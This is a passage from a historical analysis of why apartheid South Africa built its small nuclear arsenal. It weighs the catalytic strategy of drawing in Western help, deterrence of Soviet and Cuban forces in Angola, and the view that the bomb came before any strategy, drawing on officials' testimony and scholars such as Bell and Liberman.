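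The calculation depends on how likely the patron thinks a test is, so it does not require the client to have a bomb. Shaw cites work by Tristan Volpe on states that are able to make nuclear weapons but stop short of doing so, and use this position to bargain with friends as well as enemies. Shaw asks whether the threat of building a bomb could be enough to strengthen a patron's commitment. If so, the South African government was not foolish to approve its strategy in 1978, before it had a device that could explode, because it could have begun bargaining with a half-finished programme. It may have gone on to finish six bombs partly because a real device protected it if the Americans challenged it to carry out its threat.

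### What the officials said

Jeremy Shearar, a former South African ambassador to the United Nations, described much the same reasoning in comments for *Apartheid and Aggression*. If Western governments knew that a test was coming, he said, "they would want to stop us and they would then pledge support". Few officials knew about the programme, and Shearar introduced this as "the thinking", so it is unclear whether he took part in it himself. The study also quotes a description of the strategy as "a way of getting a reluctant party to become involved".

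De Klerk, in his speech to parliament, and Stumpf, two years later, both said the aim was to prompt outside intervention. Decades later, the FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* gave the same explanation, but it follows the wording of the speech so closely that it adds nothing.

Nine days after the speech, the Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation (PPNN) opened a workshop in Zimbabwe on the South African programme. According to PPNN's summary, *South Africa's Nuclear Deterrent Programme and Non-Proliferation Policy* (1993), South Africa would have exploded a device underground to convince the United States that it had the bomb "and thereby try to persuade it to intervene". The summary does not mention telling the Americans in private first.

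Pik Botha gave a harsher version on South African television on the evening of de Klerk's speech. A translation appears in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Proliferation Issues* (1993), a US government collection of foreign news reports. If the Soviet Union attacked, he said, South Africa could have gone to America, Britain or France and told them that "if you do not intervene now and prevent it", South Africa would consider using its deterrent. When the interviewer asked whom it would have used the deterrent against, Botha said the forces attacking or invading the country. He added that he had not taken part in the original decision and was relying partly on his own deductions.

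All these officials say that South Africa wanted to make Western governments intervene, but they describe different ways of doing it. In Shearar's version, the Americans help to prevent a test. In the workshop account, the test persuades them to help. Pik Botha describes South Africa threatening to use a bomb in a war.

The difference matters because once South Africa has exploded a device, the president has already suffered the loss of 10, and helping won't undo it. To have a reason to help, he would need to fear something still to come, such as more tests or a bomb dropped on Cuban soldiers. Such a bombing would be far worse for him than a test, so he might do much more to prevent it. But he would also find that threat harder to believe, and he would have been right to doubt it if the leaders planned to hold their bombs back.

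Krepon observes that every nuclear posture sends mixed messages. In Pik Botha's version, for example, any message frightening enough to bring in the Americans might also have frightened the Cubans, if they had heard about it. *A First in the Age of the Atom*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the 1993 disclosure, interpreted the aim as both deterring an attack and inducing Western governments to act.

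### The first devices

The order in which South Africa built its devices fits the catalytic reading. Atomic energy scientists finished a full-scale device in 1977 but had no highly enriched uranium to put in it. According to Stumpf, they planned to test its mechanism at the Kalahari site with depleted uranium, which would not produce a nuclear explosion. The government abandoned the site that August, and the test never took place.

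In 1978 the scientists built the smaller device that later received the first HEU core. Stumpf says they designed it for rapid deployment and for a test at the Kalahari site in support of the three-phase strategy. South Africa could therefore test a bomb more than two years before it could drop one from an aircraft. *Apartheid and Aggression* argues that a state with a catalytic posture needs only the ability to test a bomb, because that can affect the patron's decisions.

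This sequence is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any country starting a nuclear programme would build a device it could test before one it could deliver, whatever it wanted the weapons for. Stumpf's statement about the purpose of the 1978 device is more useful, though it is still only his word, given seventeen years later. South Africa also went on to make bombs for aircraft, which a purely catalytic plan needed only for the ocean detonation.

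### The 1985 review

In September 1985 the government reviewed the whole programme. P. W. Botha confirmed a limit of seven gun-type devices rather than expanding the arsenal, even though Stumpf says the security situation had not noticeably improved. Botha allowed little beyond theoretical work on more advanced designs, such as implosion bombs, which use conventional explosives to squeeze the nuclear material. The review also ended studies of making plutonium and tritium in a planned reactor. It repeated that South Africa would not use its bombs offensively on the battlefield, and it kept the three-phase strategy. Stumpf says engineers went back to inspect the Kalahari shafts, in 1987 by his dating, because a test was still a basic part of Phase 3 of that strategy.

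A handful of simple devices could be enough for a government that wanted to alarm Washington, but one that expected to fight with nuclear weapons, or to survive an attack and strike back, would probably have wanted more and better bombs. On this point the review is good evidence for the catalytic reading. Because this evidence concerns what the government built, it depends less on officials' later accounts of their intentions.

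But the limit of seven devices barely constrained the government in 1985. Armscor was finishing about one device every eighteen months, so it would not have reached the seventh until around 1990. The restrictions on advanced designs and on plutonium mattered more, because they ruled out options that people in the programme had already begun to study. A wish to save money could explain these restrictions as well as strategy could. Stumpf himself says the review was possibly the first sign that the government was turning away from the bomb.

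The number seven is also hard to explain by testing alone. According to the PPNN summary, South Africa needed seven devices to be sure of a successful test even if some failed to detonate. Yet Buys and Stumpf both say the engineers were highly confident that the simple gun-type design would work. Test sites were also limited. The same summary reports that engineers drilled three shafts in the Kalahari but that bad geology left only two usable. Two underground tests and one detonation over the ocean would have used three devices. De Klerk's explanation of the number included bombs that would remain after testing to deter an enemy, so by his own account the arsenal was larger than South Africa needed to signal Washington.

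### Whether to believe the witnesses

Most of these officials spoke in or after 1993, when they had reason to make the bomb look harmless. The day after de Klerk's speech, the CIA reported that he had disclosed the programme to end foreign and domestic scrutiny of it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Stumpf said the government had kept quiet until then because it feared an earlier admission could lead to confrontation.

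Stumpf's own answers on television that evening justify some suspicion. He told the interviewer that South Africa had built devices, not weapons in the true sense, and could have used them only in an underground test. When pressed, he admitted that an aircraft or a missile could theoretically have delivered one. By 1993 Armscor had built several bombs specifically for aircraft, so his first answer was badly misleading.

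The *Weekly Mail*, an anti-apartheid newspaper, said that week that de Klerk had hidden more than he revealed. Its report, which the Foreign Broadcast Information Service republished, claimed that South Africa had guided nuclear bombs, small warheads for its long-range artillery and devices that would fit in a satchel. The claim about guided bombs was close to the truth, because South Africa had nuclear glide bombs from 1983. The artillery claim is doubtful because the devices were too big for a field gun, at about 65 centimetres across and 1.8 metres long according to the PPNN summary, and the government never approved building a smaller nuclear shell.

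The witnesses did play things down, but this is only weak evidence for or against the catalytic reading. An official in 1993 who wanted only to look harmless could most easily have said that the bombs had no purpose. Several took that line. *Apartheid and Aggression* quotes David Steward calling the idea of getting political leverage from them "completely cock-eyed". Deon Fourie, who taught nuclear strategy at the South African Defence College, blamed the programme on "haywire thinking" by unsophisticated politicians and soldiers.

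De Klerk admitted to a plan for putting pressure on the United States just after Washington had lifted its nuclear sanctions on South Africa. Although he used the mild word "persuade", this was an odd thing to invent about a government whose goodwill he needed. Pik Botha's version is even harder to explain as an attempt to make the bomb look harmless, because in it South Africa would threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the West stepped in. He said this a few hours after de Klerk had told parliament that the government never intended to use them.

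The witnesses also disagreed on points they would probably have settled if they had prepared a story together. Barletta and Ellington note that de Klerk dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974, while Stumpf maintained that the programme officially remained peaceful until about 1977. This disagreement makes their agreement about Western help more convincing, though their accounts aren't fully independent. Stumpf chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, and he and de Klerk had worked from the same files before officials destroyed them.

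They had most reason to hide any plan to use the bombs on people, so their testimony is good evidence that South Africa wanted to bring in the West but weak evidence that this was its only aim. Some support for the first point comes from outside South Africa. In 1984, nine years before de Klerk disclosed the arsenal, CIA analysts judged that a South African threat to test would "put the United States in an awkward position".

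## The view that the bombs were meant to restrain Soviet and Cuban forces

Phase 1 of South Africa's three-phase plan was supposed to make the Soviet Union and its allies cautious before anyone spoke to the Americans. Some scholars and analysts think this was a larger part of the bombs' purpose than officials admitted after 1993. A senior South African officer wanted nuclear missiles three years before the plan existed, and Armscor later worked on weapons that South Africa would not have needed just to threaten a test. South Africa also began attacking Angola far more often within a year of completing its first usable device.

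### The Armstrong memorandum

In March 1975 Lieutenant General R. F. Armstrong, the South African chief of defence staff, sent Admiral Hugo Biermann, the head of the SADF, a three-page memorandum that recommended buying Jericho missiles from Israel. An online archive lists it as *Memorandum, Lt-General Raymond Fullarton Armstrong, US Department of Defense, Israel-South Africa* (1975), but Armstrong was a South African officer, so the title is wrong. In *Israel and the South African Bomb* (2004), the political scientist Peter Liberman calls the memo the earliest clear evidence that anyone in the South African government wanted nuclear weapons for military use.

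Armstrong assumed that the missiles would carry nuclear warheads, which South Africa would either make or get from another country. *Declassified documents on apartheid South Africa* (2010), by the South African History Archive (SAHA), which obtained the memo's release, summarises his reasoning. He feared that a hostile African state might acquire a nuclear weapon from China, and he thought the United States was too interested in better relations with the communist powers to help South Africa. He wanted a missile, or a weapon that a pilot could release from a distance, such as a guided glide bomb, because the 1973 Arab-Israeli war had shown how vulnerable aircraft were to modern air defences. According to Liberman, the possible attackers also included "terrorist organizations" and a "liberation army" of the Organisation of African Unity.

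Armstrong's reasoning was almost the reverse of the catalytic plan. He wanted the bomb because he expected no help from the West, and he thought it would deter enemies who knew that South Africa had it and would use it. He added that the missiles would help South Africa "negotiate from a position of strength", which Liberman thinks may refer to some kind of coercion.

The memo is weaker evidence about the Soviet Union and Cuba, because Armstrong mentioned neither and Cuban troops did not reach Angola in large numbers until later that year. Liberman calls Armstrong's reasoning "rather paranoid and crude". Armstrong did not explain why China would hand over a nuclear weapon, or how South Africa could retaliate against guerrillas it had trouble finding. Buys, who later helped write the nuclear strategy, told Liberman that the idea of a nuclear threat to South Africa so soon after 1975 was crazy.

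It is also unclear how many people agreed with Armstrong. He cited a study by the SADF's director of strategic studies, but General Jack Dutton, who succeeded Armstrong in 1976, remembered no discussion of Jerichos or nuclear weapons. Liberman suspects that Vorster or P. W. Botha had already shown an interest, because Israel would have taken a great diplomatic risk by offering such missiles to a government that had not. A Guardian report carried by the newspaper Dawn supports him, dating the memo to the day of a meeting with Israeli officials and describing it as the basis for a direct request to Israel. SAHA dates the memo to 21 March, nine days before Botha and the Israeli defence minister, Shimon Peres, signed a secret military agreement. South Africa apparently never received the missiles.

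### Hints of a secret weapon

Once South Africa had a nuclear strategy, its ministers deliberately made other governments wonder about it. P. W. Botha spoke in 1979 of weapons that the country's enemies didn't know about, and *Apartheid and Aggression* notes that other ministers referred publicly to a "secret weapon". According to Pabian, Pik Botha told reporters in Vienna in August 1988 that South Africa had the "capability to make" a nuclear weapon "should we want to", and refused to elaborate.

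South Africa's public hints about its nuclear capability reached Moscow, Havana and Luanda as well as Washington. If it had wanted only to alarm Washington, it could have done so in a private conversation, with less embarrassment.

The South African foreign ministry gave a more explicit reason for keeping the enemy uncertain in a secret memorandum to the US government in May 1981, later leaked to an American lobby group. It wrote that South Africa would not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because signing would "set the minds of its would-be attackers at rest". The ministry had an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because the Americans wanted South Africa to sign. But it wrote the memorandum twelve years before the arsenal became public, and it was explaining a policy that South Africa was following.

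The hints are weaker evidence, because P. W. Botha had been making similar claims long before South Africa had a bomb. A 1967 text in South African History Online's *Bonn* (2016) reports that, as defence minister, he announced a "secret weapon" that would "ensure the safety of South Africa". The text dates the announcement to December 1965, which is probably wrong, because according to Horton he became defence minister in 1966. Either way, South Africa was more than ten years from producing its first highly enriched uranium.

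In a January 1980 assessment, CIA and State Department analysts suggested that Pretoria might expect its bombs to "give the Soviets serious pause", encourage the West to intervene and, if everything else failed, be useful in battle. The analysts thought the bombs would be no use against guerrillas or urban unrest, the main threats for the next several years. South Africa could threaten neighbouring capitals, ports or troops massed on its borders, but doing so would risk provoking Moscow into new commitments to the threatened countries.

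### Glide bombs, missiles and bigger warheads

To threaten a nuclear test, a country needs only a device and somewhere to explode it, but South Africa went on to build a nuclear glide bomb, the kind of weapon Armstrong had suggested in 1975. Liberman describes the bomb, called the H2, as television-guided and heavily dependent on Israeli technology.

The South African Defence Force (SADF) also remained interested in missiles. An archive summary of its *Report on Special Visit to Israel* (1979) records that Major General Gleeson went there in February 1979 "in connection with a long range surface-to-surface missile". The visit came after the government had approved the three-phase strategy but nine months before it had a device with an HEU core. According to Liberman, Armscor told the cabinet in 1987 that it could use an Israeli design to build a missile that would land within 300 yards of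 a target in Nairobi, about 2,500 kilometres away.

Horton reports that the SADF wanted ballistic missiles because its ageing Buccaneer bombers were increasingly vulnerable to Cuban air defences. That concern is hard to explain if the bombs were meant only for demonstration. A Buccaneer dropping a bomb over empty ocean would not face Cuban air defences, so the officers must have been thinking about targets that Cubans were defending, whether they wanted to attack those targets or only to make the threat of an attack believable.

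Armscor's plans for bigger warheads also suggest, though less clearly, that the bombs were meant to restrain Soviet and Cuban forces. Its engineers were reviewing implosion designs and boosted ones, in which a small amount of fusion makes a fission bomb more powerful. Horton writes that boosting could have raised the yield from 15–20 kilotons to as much as 100. Armscor hoped to upgrade the arsenal by 2000, and it had just finished a new plant, Advena Central Laboratories, when the government ended the programme. Pabian adds that Armscor's original programme included studies of thermonuclear weapons. A larger explosion would have done more damage in a war, but a small test would probably have upset Washington nearly as much as a large one.

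This work has other explanations. South African scientists were considering implosion and boosted designs by 1973, before Portugal's withdrawal and the arrival of Cuban troops, so the interest in advanced weapons did not start as a response to either. An archive's summary of *New Information on South Africa's Nuclear Program* (1983) also dates work on implosion and thermonuclear designs from 1973, though it puts the discovery of the Kalahari test site two years too late. Armscor also had an interest in prolonging the programme. Horton says it gave advanced designs low priority until they offered a way to do so.

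Liberman points out that the missiles were of little use for the strategy South Africa had adopted, and suggests that its leaders were copying Israel, which they admired as another small, isolated state surrounded by enemies. If so, the missiles are better evidence of what Botha and his generals thought a serious nuclear power should own than of whom they meant to deter.

The glide bomb is better evidence than the missile or warhead studies because South Africa built it and kept it. But owning a weapon that could hit the enemy did not commit South Africa to using it against them. The politicians never approved the battlefield use that Buys and his colleagues discussed as a fourth stage. Horton interprets even the reported targeting of Luanda as a way to bring in the West if the Cubans invaded.

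### Bell's theory

*Apartheid and Aggression*, by the political scientist Mark Bell, makes the most developed argument that the bombs affected the war. Bell accepts that South Africa had a catalytic plan. He argues that the plan also gave its leaders several chances to stop a war from growing out of control, and that this made them more willing to attack Angola.

Bell calls his general theory nuclear opportunism. A state that gets nuclear weapons uses them to pursue what it already wanted, and what it wants most depends on its situation. If it is at war or its territory is in serious danger, as South Africa's leaders believed theirs was, it will try to improve its position against the source of the threat. Bell distinguishes six ways in which a state's foreign policy might change and compares his predictions for South Africa with what happened after late 1979:

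| Behaviour | Meaning | Predicted increase? | Increase found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | Pursuing existing aims more forcefully | Yes | Yes |
| Steadfastness | Defending the status quo more firmly | Yes | No clear change |
| Independence | Acting against the wishes of allies | No | No |
| Bolstering | Strengthening allies | No | No |
| Expansion | Taking on new interests abroad | No | No |
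| Compromise | Accepting less in a dispute | No | No |

Five of the six predictions came true, but three of those are weak evidence for the theory, because almost any theory would have got them right. South Africa had no real allies to defy or strengthen, and it was struggling so hard to keep what it had that it could not take on new interests abroad. The prediction about compromise is a better test, because some scholars think nuclear weapons make states secure enough to compromise. The case for the theory rests mainly on the prediction about aggression.

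Bell regards South Africa as a hard case for his theory because it already had the strongest army in the region, its arsenal was small and secret, and its leaders wanted to preserve the existing order. If nuclear weapons changed the behaviour of a country like that, they probably affect how other countries behave too.

He uses his interviews and declassified files to show how this might have happened. He first argues that South Africa wanted to do more in Angola but feared the Soviet response, and the interviews on this point are detailed and convincing. Major General Gert Opperman recalled commanding an operation 250 kilometres inside Zambia and having to leave overnight, though he wanted another week or two. Colonel Jan Breytenbach said three battalions could have held Angola's Cunene province, but the Russians would then have returned in force. Ambassador Victor Zazeraj remembered that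 Soviet officers put large hammers and sickles on their tents, and that the South African Air Force had orders not to hit their camp.

Second, Bell argues that officials thought the bomb would help with this problem. Buys told him the three-phase strategy was "absolutely" meant to help South Africa deter and control escalation. Major General Roland de Vries said its purpose was to create "a silent fear on the side of the Cubans and the Russians". Opperman said Botha and Malan both thought the weapons had a clear political purpose.

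From these two steps Bell infers a third, that the bomb made attacks less risky and so encouraged them. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a raid into Angola is worth 3 to South Africa but carries a 20 per cent chance of a Soviet escalation that would cost it 20. The expected cost is 4, so the raid isn't worth it. If fear of the bomb halves the chance of Soviet escalation, the expected cost falls to 2, and the raid becomes attractive. (The numbers are invented, and Bell gives none.)

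However, South Africa could get the same result without deterring the Soviet Union. If the chance of Soviet escalation stays at 20 per cent but American help would halve the damage, the expected damage again falls to 2. South Africa might therefore have attacked more often because it thought it could bring in the Americans. Even if Bell is right that the bomb led to more raids, we cannot tell from the raids whether South Africa was counting on Soviet fear or American help.

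None of Bell's witnesses said outright that the bomb made South Africa more aggressive. Zazeraj came closest, saying the military thought that an enemy who believed in the bomb "made their lives a whole lot easier". Bell finds this unsurprising, since few people would volunteer that nuclear weapons had helped apartheid South Africa invade its neighbours. Bell may be right, but no witness directly supports the most important step in the argument. Few officials knew about the bombs at the time, so some of these men may also have been describing a purpose they learned about later.

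### Operations in Angola before and after the bomb

Bell looks for a change in late 1979, when South Africa first had a device it could test. He counts three major operations in Angola from 1977 to 1979 (Seiljag, Reindeer and Rekstok) and fourteen in the next three years.

Some of the new operations were also much larger and longer. In Operation Sceptic, in mid-1980, South African troops hunted SWAPO inside Angola for about three weeks instead of striking and leaving. In August 1981, South Africa sent more than 4,000 troops on Operation Protea, and afterwards it kept a semi-permanent force in Cunene province. That November, Operation Daisy reached 300 kilometres into Angola.

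Bell also says that South Africa became more comfortable operating deep inside Angola, but his figures show that the depth of operations changed less than their number. At its deepest point, the median operation was 74 kilometres from the border before the bomb and 81 afterwards. One of the three earlier operations went beyond 100 kilometres, as did six of the fourteen later ones. South Africa therefore made more deep attacks mainly because it made more attacks overall. The longer stays are better evidence of a new attitude to risk, because a force that remains in Angola for weeks gives the other side time to respond.

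Bell also counts militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. South Africa averaged 1.25 a year in the ten years before it had the bomb and 1.55 in the ten years after. That is a rise of about a quarter, but only three more disputes in a decade. The increase could easily be chance, because if disputes broke out at random at a steady rate of 14 a decade, two successive decades would differ by about four on average.

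The choice of date is also a problem, because South Africa completed its device in secret, so Soviet and Cuban leaders had no reason to become more afraid in November 1979. They had already learned of the Kalahari test site in 1977. On 22 September 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion. South Africa denied responsibility, and Horton says it could not yet have made enough HEU for a bomb. But the CIA and State Department analysts wrote that many Soviet-bloc and Third World governments immediately assumed South Africa had nuclear weapons.

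If the bombs worked by keeping enemies uncertain, those public events should have mattered more than the unannounced device. Bell chose November 1979 because that was when South Africa could first carry out a threat to test. His comparison therefore fits a government that had gained a way to pressure Washington at least as well as one that had gained a way to frighten Moscow.

### Other reasons for the attacks

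South Africa's army grew throughout this period, and some former South African officials think that explains the change. David Steward told Bell that the troops in Operation Savannah had only rudimentary guns from the Second World War and had overextended themselves, but that the SADF was much better equipped by the 1980s. South Africa spent $359 million on its military in 1970. By 1979 the yearly figure had reached $2.24 billion, and by 1989 it was $3.6 billion.

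Bell gives three replies. South Africa's military strength grew steadily, with no jump in 1979 to match the jump in operations. Savannah had already shown that South Africa could fight deep inside Angola, yet the country attempted nothing so large again until it had the bomb. Governments also buy the forces they intend to use, so the new weapons resulted from South Africa's wish to be more aggressive.

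The first reply is fair, but a steady build-up can still produce a sudden change once an army has enough guns and vehicles for a new kind of operation. Operation Savannah showed that South African columns could drive far into Angola, but it does not settle the matter because only in 1980 and 1981 did they begin to stay there. The third reply is a problem for Bell because spending had already increased sixfold by 1979. If that increase reflected a growing willingness to escalate, the willingness was growing before the bomb existed.

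Bell does not test the change of prime minister as a rival explanation, although his own evidence makes it an obvious one. At the end of 1977 Vorster reluctantly agreed to stronger action against SWAPO, but he ruled out aircraft and required high-level approval for every operation. Botha, who had wanted to fight since the mid-1970s, replaced him in September 1978. In 1979 Malan submitted a proposal to the State Security Council to keep Angola "as unstable and fluid as possible", and Botha approved a more active role for the SADF. Bell quotes a historian who writes that the war against SWAPO "began in earnest in 1979", but South Africa had no device it could test for most of that year.

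Botha governed for fourteen months before the device was ready, and Bell records only two modest operations in that time, both in March 1979. If a more aggressive leader were the whole explanation, there might have been more operations. But fourteen months is not very long for a new government to change its strategy and prepare an army for it. The leaders may also have planned the new campaign knowing that the bomb was nearly ready, in which case both explanations could be partly right.

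Ronald Reagan's election can explain only the later attacks. South Africa launched Operation Sceptic in May 1980, while Jimmy Carter was still president. Three of the fourteen operations came before the election that November, and a fourth came in December. The other ten, including Protea and Daisy, followed Reagan's inauguration in January 1981. In May 1981, senior SADF officers decided that they had to dominate territory in Angola instead of raiding bases and leaving. By then, Reagan was president, and he worried more about Soviet influence than about apartheid.

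Bell discusses Reagan's sympathy for South Africa only when he asks whether the bomb made the country more independent of the United States. He does not ask whether a friendlier administration made it easier for South Africa to invade Angola. His interviews give some reason to doubt that it did, since de Vries said that South Africa did not fear losing American support because it had so little to lose. Yet a government that planned to ask Reagan for help in an emergency presumably cared somewhat about what he thought.

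Bell examines only one country and one turning point, and so cannot separate the effect of the bomb from these other causes, or those causes from one another. The new leader, the stronger army and the first device all arrived within a few years, and Zimbabwe's independence in 1980 removed South Africa's last friendly neighbour at about the same time. Bell quotes no record of the State Security Council discussing the bomb when it approved an attack, though such a record would help a great deal.

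South Africa still worried about escalation after it had the bomb. In 1981 its foreign ministry warned that each attack on the ANC in Mozambique could give Russia a pretext to sink "her bear-claws deeper into that state". After Protea, the Soviet Union sent Angola more tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. In November 1983 a Soviet diplomat told a South African official that Moscow would give Angola all the support it needed, and South Africa responded with another large invasion, Operation Askari. Bell interprets this response as a sign that the government had become less afraid of Soviet escalation. If the bombs were also meant to prevent that escalation, they were not very effective.

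## The view that the bomb came first and the strategy later

South African scientists began work on nuclear explosives about seven years before the government had a written strategy for using them. By the time it had one, the scientists had built a device that was complete except for its uranium. On this view, scientists and officials wanted the bombs for reasons other than bringing in the Americans or frightening the Soviets, and the strategy gave the weapons a respectable purpose afterwards.

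### From mining explosives to a finished device

According to Pabian, South African officials say they got the idea of using nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes from the United States, whose Plowshare programme promoted it. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Board, which later became part of the Atomic Energy Corporation, set up a committee to study whether such explosions would be practical and economic in mining. That same year the government decided to build its pilot enrichment plant, so the board could expect to have highly enriched uranium eventually. In March 1971 the minister of mines, Carl de Wet, authorised secret research.

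David Albright's *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1994) traces the next steps. J. W. de Villiers, who probably ran the project in the 1970s, said that only three engineers worked on the early designs. The board had no suitable laboratory, so in 1972 and 1973 a small team worked at Somchem, a propellants establishment in the Cape, whose managers may not have known what the team was doing. In May 1974 the team fired a scale model of a gun-type device with a non-nuclear projectile, which convinced the board that a nuclear explosive was feasible. Vorster approved a device and a test site that year. The team tested a full-scale model with natural uranium in 1976, and by mid-1977 the board had a device that was complete except for its HEU.

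When de Wet gave his permission, Portugal still controlled Angola, and the Cuban army would not arrive for another four years. The danger that the three-phase plan was meant to counter did not yet exist.

The board's test schedule is even harder to reconcile with the three-phase plan. Barletta and Ellington record that the board meant to follow the dummy test of August 1977 with a real nuclear explosion in 1978. Foreign seismographs would probably have detected the explosion, ending the uncertainty that Phase 1 depended on. South Africa would also have carried out the test reserved for Phase 3 before asking the West for anything.

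South Africa's secret survived partly because a Soviet satellite found the test site and partly because the uranium came late. Vorster ordered his officials to write a strategy only after the satellite's discovery, when he had a device he could no longer test without a heavy penalty. France had warned of "grave consequences", which Albright takes as a hint that it might cancel the reactors it was supplying for the Koeberg power station. Keeping the bomb secret and saving the test for an emergency made the best of a situation South Africa had not chosen.

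### When the programme became military

The sources give four dates for the change from peaceful explosives to weapons.

| Date | Who gives it | What happened, on this account | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | A US intelligence report of 1983 | South Africa formally launched a weapons programme | The decision came before Portugal's collapse, so the war in Angola cannot explain it |
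| 1974 | De Klerk, de Villiers and IAEA officials | Vorster approved a limited nuclear deterrent | South Africa worked on weapons for about four years without a written strategy |
| 1977 | Stumpf | The official aim changed from peaceful uses to deterrence | The change followed the Cubans' arrival in Angola, and a strategy followed within about a year |
| October 1978 | Armscor officials | P. W. Botha shifted the emphasis to weapons | The government chose weapons and a strategy within months of each other |

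The 1973 date is hard to assess because censors deleted the source of the claim from the released American report. De Villiers's support for 1974 deserves more weight, because he had led a civilian scientific programme and had good reason to call it peaceful for as long as possible.

The later dates suit the organisations that give them. Stumpf ran the Atomic Energy Corporation, and his date implies that its scientists' early work was peaceful. An Armscor official told Albright that the board's whole programme was civilian because the board "did not fly anything", which would mean the military programme began only when Armscor was about to take over. But Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, an article on why South Africa disarmed, reports that Liberman also found "clear evidence" that the programme had become military in 1977. South Africa obtained 30 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen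 used to boost the yield of nuclear weapons, from Israel that year, according to the transcript of a secret trial held in 1988.

If Vorster gave his approval in 1974, the month also matters, because the Lisbon coup that April put his buffer to the north at risk. Pabian dates the report that declared a device feasible to early 1974, so Vorster may have given his approval before the coup. Albright places the approval after the May experiment, when Vorster already knew that he might lose the buffer.

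The dispute is partly about words, since the same device could have been used for mining or war. Still, there are reasons to doubt the mining story. Albright estimates that the enrichment plant could at best have made about 60 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one device, so each mining explosion would have used up a year's production. The government also classified the work as top secret, and guarded it more closely after other countries reacted badly to India's "peaceful" nuclear test in May 1974. But a government that had seen this reaction might have wanted to hide even a sincere mining project, so the secrecy does not prove a military purpose.

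Even if Armscor's date is right, the scientists had finished a device before anyone decided that it should be a weapon. But the bomb-first view is much stronger if de Klerk's date is right, because South Africa would then have knowingly spent years building a weapon before working out what to do with it.

### Liberman's three explanations

In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) made the fullest attempt to settle why South Africa built the bomb. He drew on dozens of interviews with people who had made nuclear policy, and compared three explanations for why the government built the weapons and later scrapped them.

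The first explanation is security, the idea that states build nuclear weapons because they face threats. It correctly predicts that South Africa would build the bomb, but Liberman thinks the prediction is weak because the threat was remote and nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it. The timing of the main decisions fits this explanation, but what he calls "doctrinal confusion" does not, since a government that wanted the bomb to meet a particular danger should have had a clear idea of how the bomb would help.

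The explanation closest to the bomb-first view is organisational politics. Agencies that design and build weapons gain money and standing from them, so they press for more. Liberman found some support for this in the record of how officials made decisions. Secrecy helped the nuclear establishment, presumably because it kept out people who might have argued against the programme. But armed forces are often ambivalent about nuclear weapons, so the theory does not strongly predict that South Africa would build them. And politicians made the decisive choices to build the bombs and to give them up.

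Liberman's remaining explanation is international pressure and how much a government minds it. Babbage traces the idea to the political scientist Etel Solingen. Leaders who want foreign trade and investment dislike nuclear programmes, which cost money and bring sanctions. Inward-looking nationalists see political benefits in them and care less about foreign disapproval. This could explain why Botha's government kept a programme that de Klerk's was eager to abandon, but it does little to explain what Botha thought the bombs would do.

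Liberman finds partial support for each explanation. He does not treat South Africa as a decisive test, because the three make weak, overlapping predictions. Under any of them, a frightened government with ambitious scientists and little trade to lose would have built the bomb. In an exchange with him, *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions* (2002), Helen Purkitt and Stephen Burgess object that he left out the leaders' psychology. Psychology might help explain the confusion over doctrine, since leaders who felt besieged could have wanted the ultimate weapon without thinking through how they would use it.

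The best evidence of that confusion comes from Buys, who worked on the board's explosives team and later managed Armscor's bomb factory. According to Babbage's summary of Liberman, Buys set up a working group in 1983 because "nobody had actually sat down and worked out a proper strategy". He feared that without one, leaders in a desperate situation might make an irrational decision. A year later the group had a three-phase strategy, which the government approved in 1986 or 1987. Other sources date the approval to 1978.

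The word "proper" is compatible with an earlier, thinner document, which secrecy may have kept Buys from seeing. He may also have overstated how much was missing before he started. But in 1983 South Africa already had two devices, and Buys, who was in charge of making more, knew of no strategy he considered adequate. So whatever Botha approved in 1978 can hardly have guided the work at the factory.

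### What the engineers wanted

Albright asked South African scientists, engineers and policy-makers why the country had built the bombs. They told him the weapons came from a "technological can-do mentality" while South Africa was becoming more isolated, and that the government gradually developed a political strategy for them. All of them said nobody had ever intended the weapons for military use.

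Some of Armscor's later work supports this view. Armscor began its implosion programme in the mid-1980s without a firm plan to build an implosion bomb. One official said that advanced projects helped to keep the scientists and technicians interested in their routine work on gun-type devices. Armscor built the new Advena laboratories partly for reasons unrelated to Angola: the workforce at the factory was growing, from about 100 in the early 1980s to 300 by 1989, staff had tired of its cramped, windowless rooms, and Armscor wanted a site where it could receive visitors without revealing what it made. The laboratories and improvements to the old building together cost 36 million rand.

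Armscor also interpreted the strategy as requiring the kind of bomb it built. Its officials argued that any devices shown to a Western government in Phase 2 would have had to be deliverable, because the visitors might not have taken a test device seriously. This is reasonable, since an American president might well worry more about a bomb that could be dropped on Cuban troops. But the board's 1979 device was enough for an underground test, Armscor's job was to build bombs that aircraft could drop, and an organisation that wanted to build such bombs anyway would have made the same argument.

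However, the engineers have reason to prefer this account, since enthusiasm for a technical challenge is a much more comfortable motive than a wish to frighten or kill people. Their claim that the weapons had no military purpose is hard to reconcile with the bombing practice and target lists that Horton describes. The account also leaves out the government's financial support. The enrichment plant needed years of trial and error, and Albright credits its success partly to the government's willingness to keep funding it.

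When that support stopped, the scientists could not replace it. The Atomic Energy Corporation wanted a 150-megawatt reactor on the Cape coast that could have produced plutonium and tritium. The weapons programme stopped funding it in 1985, and the corporation tried to save the reactor by finding it a civilian use. The project had ended by 1990, with little more than basic groundwork done. If the scientists had been in control, they would probably have got their reactor.

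### The insiders who thought it made no sense

The strongest support for the bomb-first view seems to be the scorn of David Steward and Deon Fourie. Steward dismisses the idea of leverage and says in *Apartheid and Aggression* that acquiring the bombs "made very little sense at all". If people this close to the government saw no purpose in the weapons, perhaps they had none.

But neither man belonged to the small group that made decisions about the bombs. Steward was a diplomat and head of the government's information bureau before he worked for de Klerk, and Fourie was a lecturer who advised the SADF.

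De Klerk's account is harder to reconcile with belief in the plan. According to Babbage, he had known about the programme since 1978, when he was the minister responsible for energy. In his memoirs he wrote that by 1989 keeping the weapons no longer made sense, "if it ever had in the first place". He was justifying his decision to scrap them, but he was also doubting a strategy he had described to parliament.

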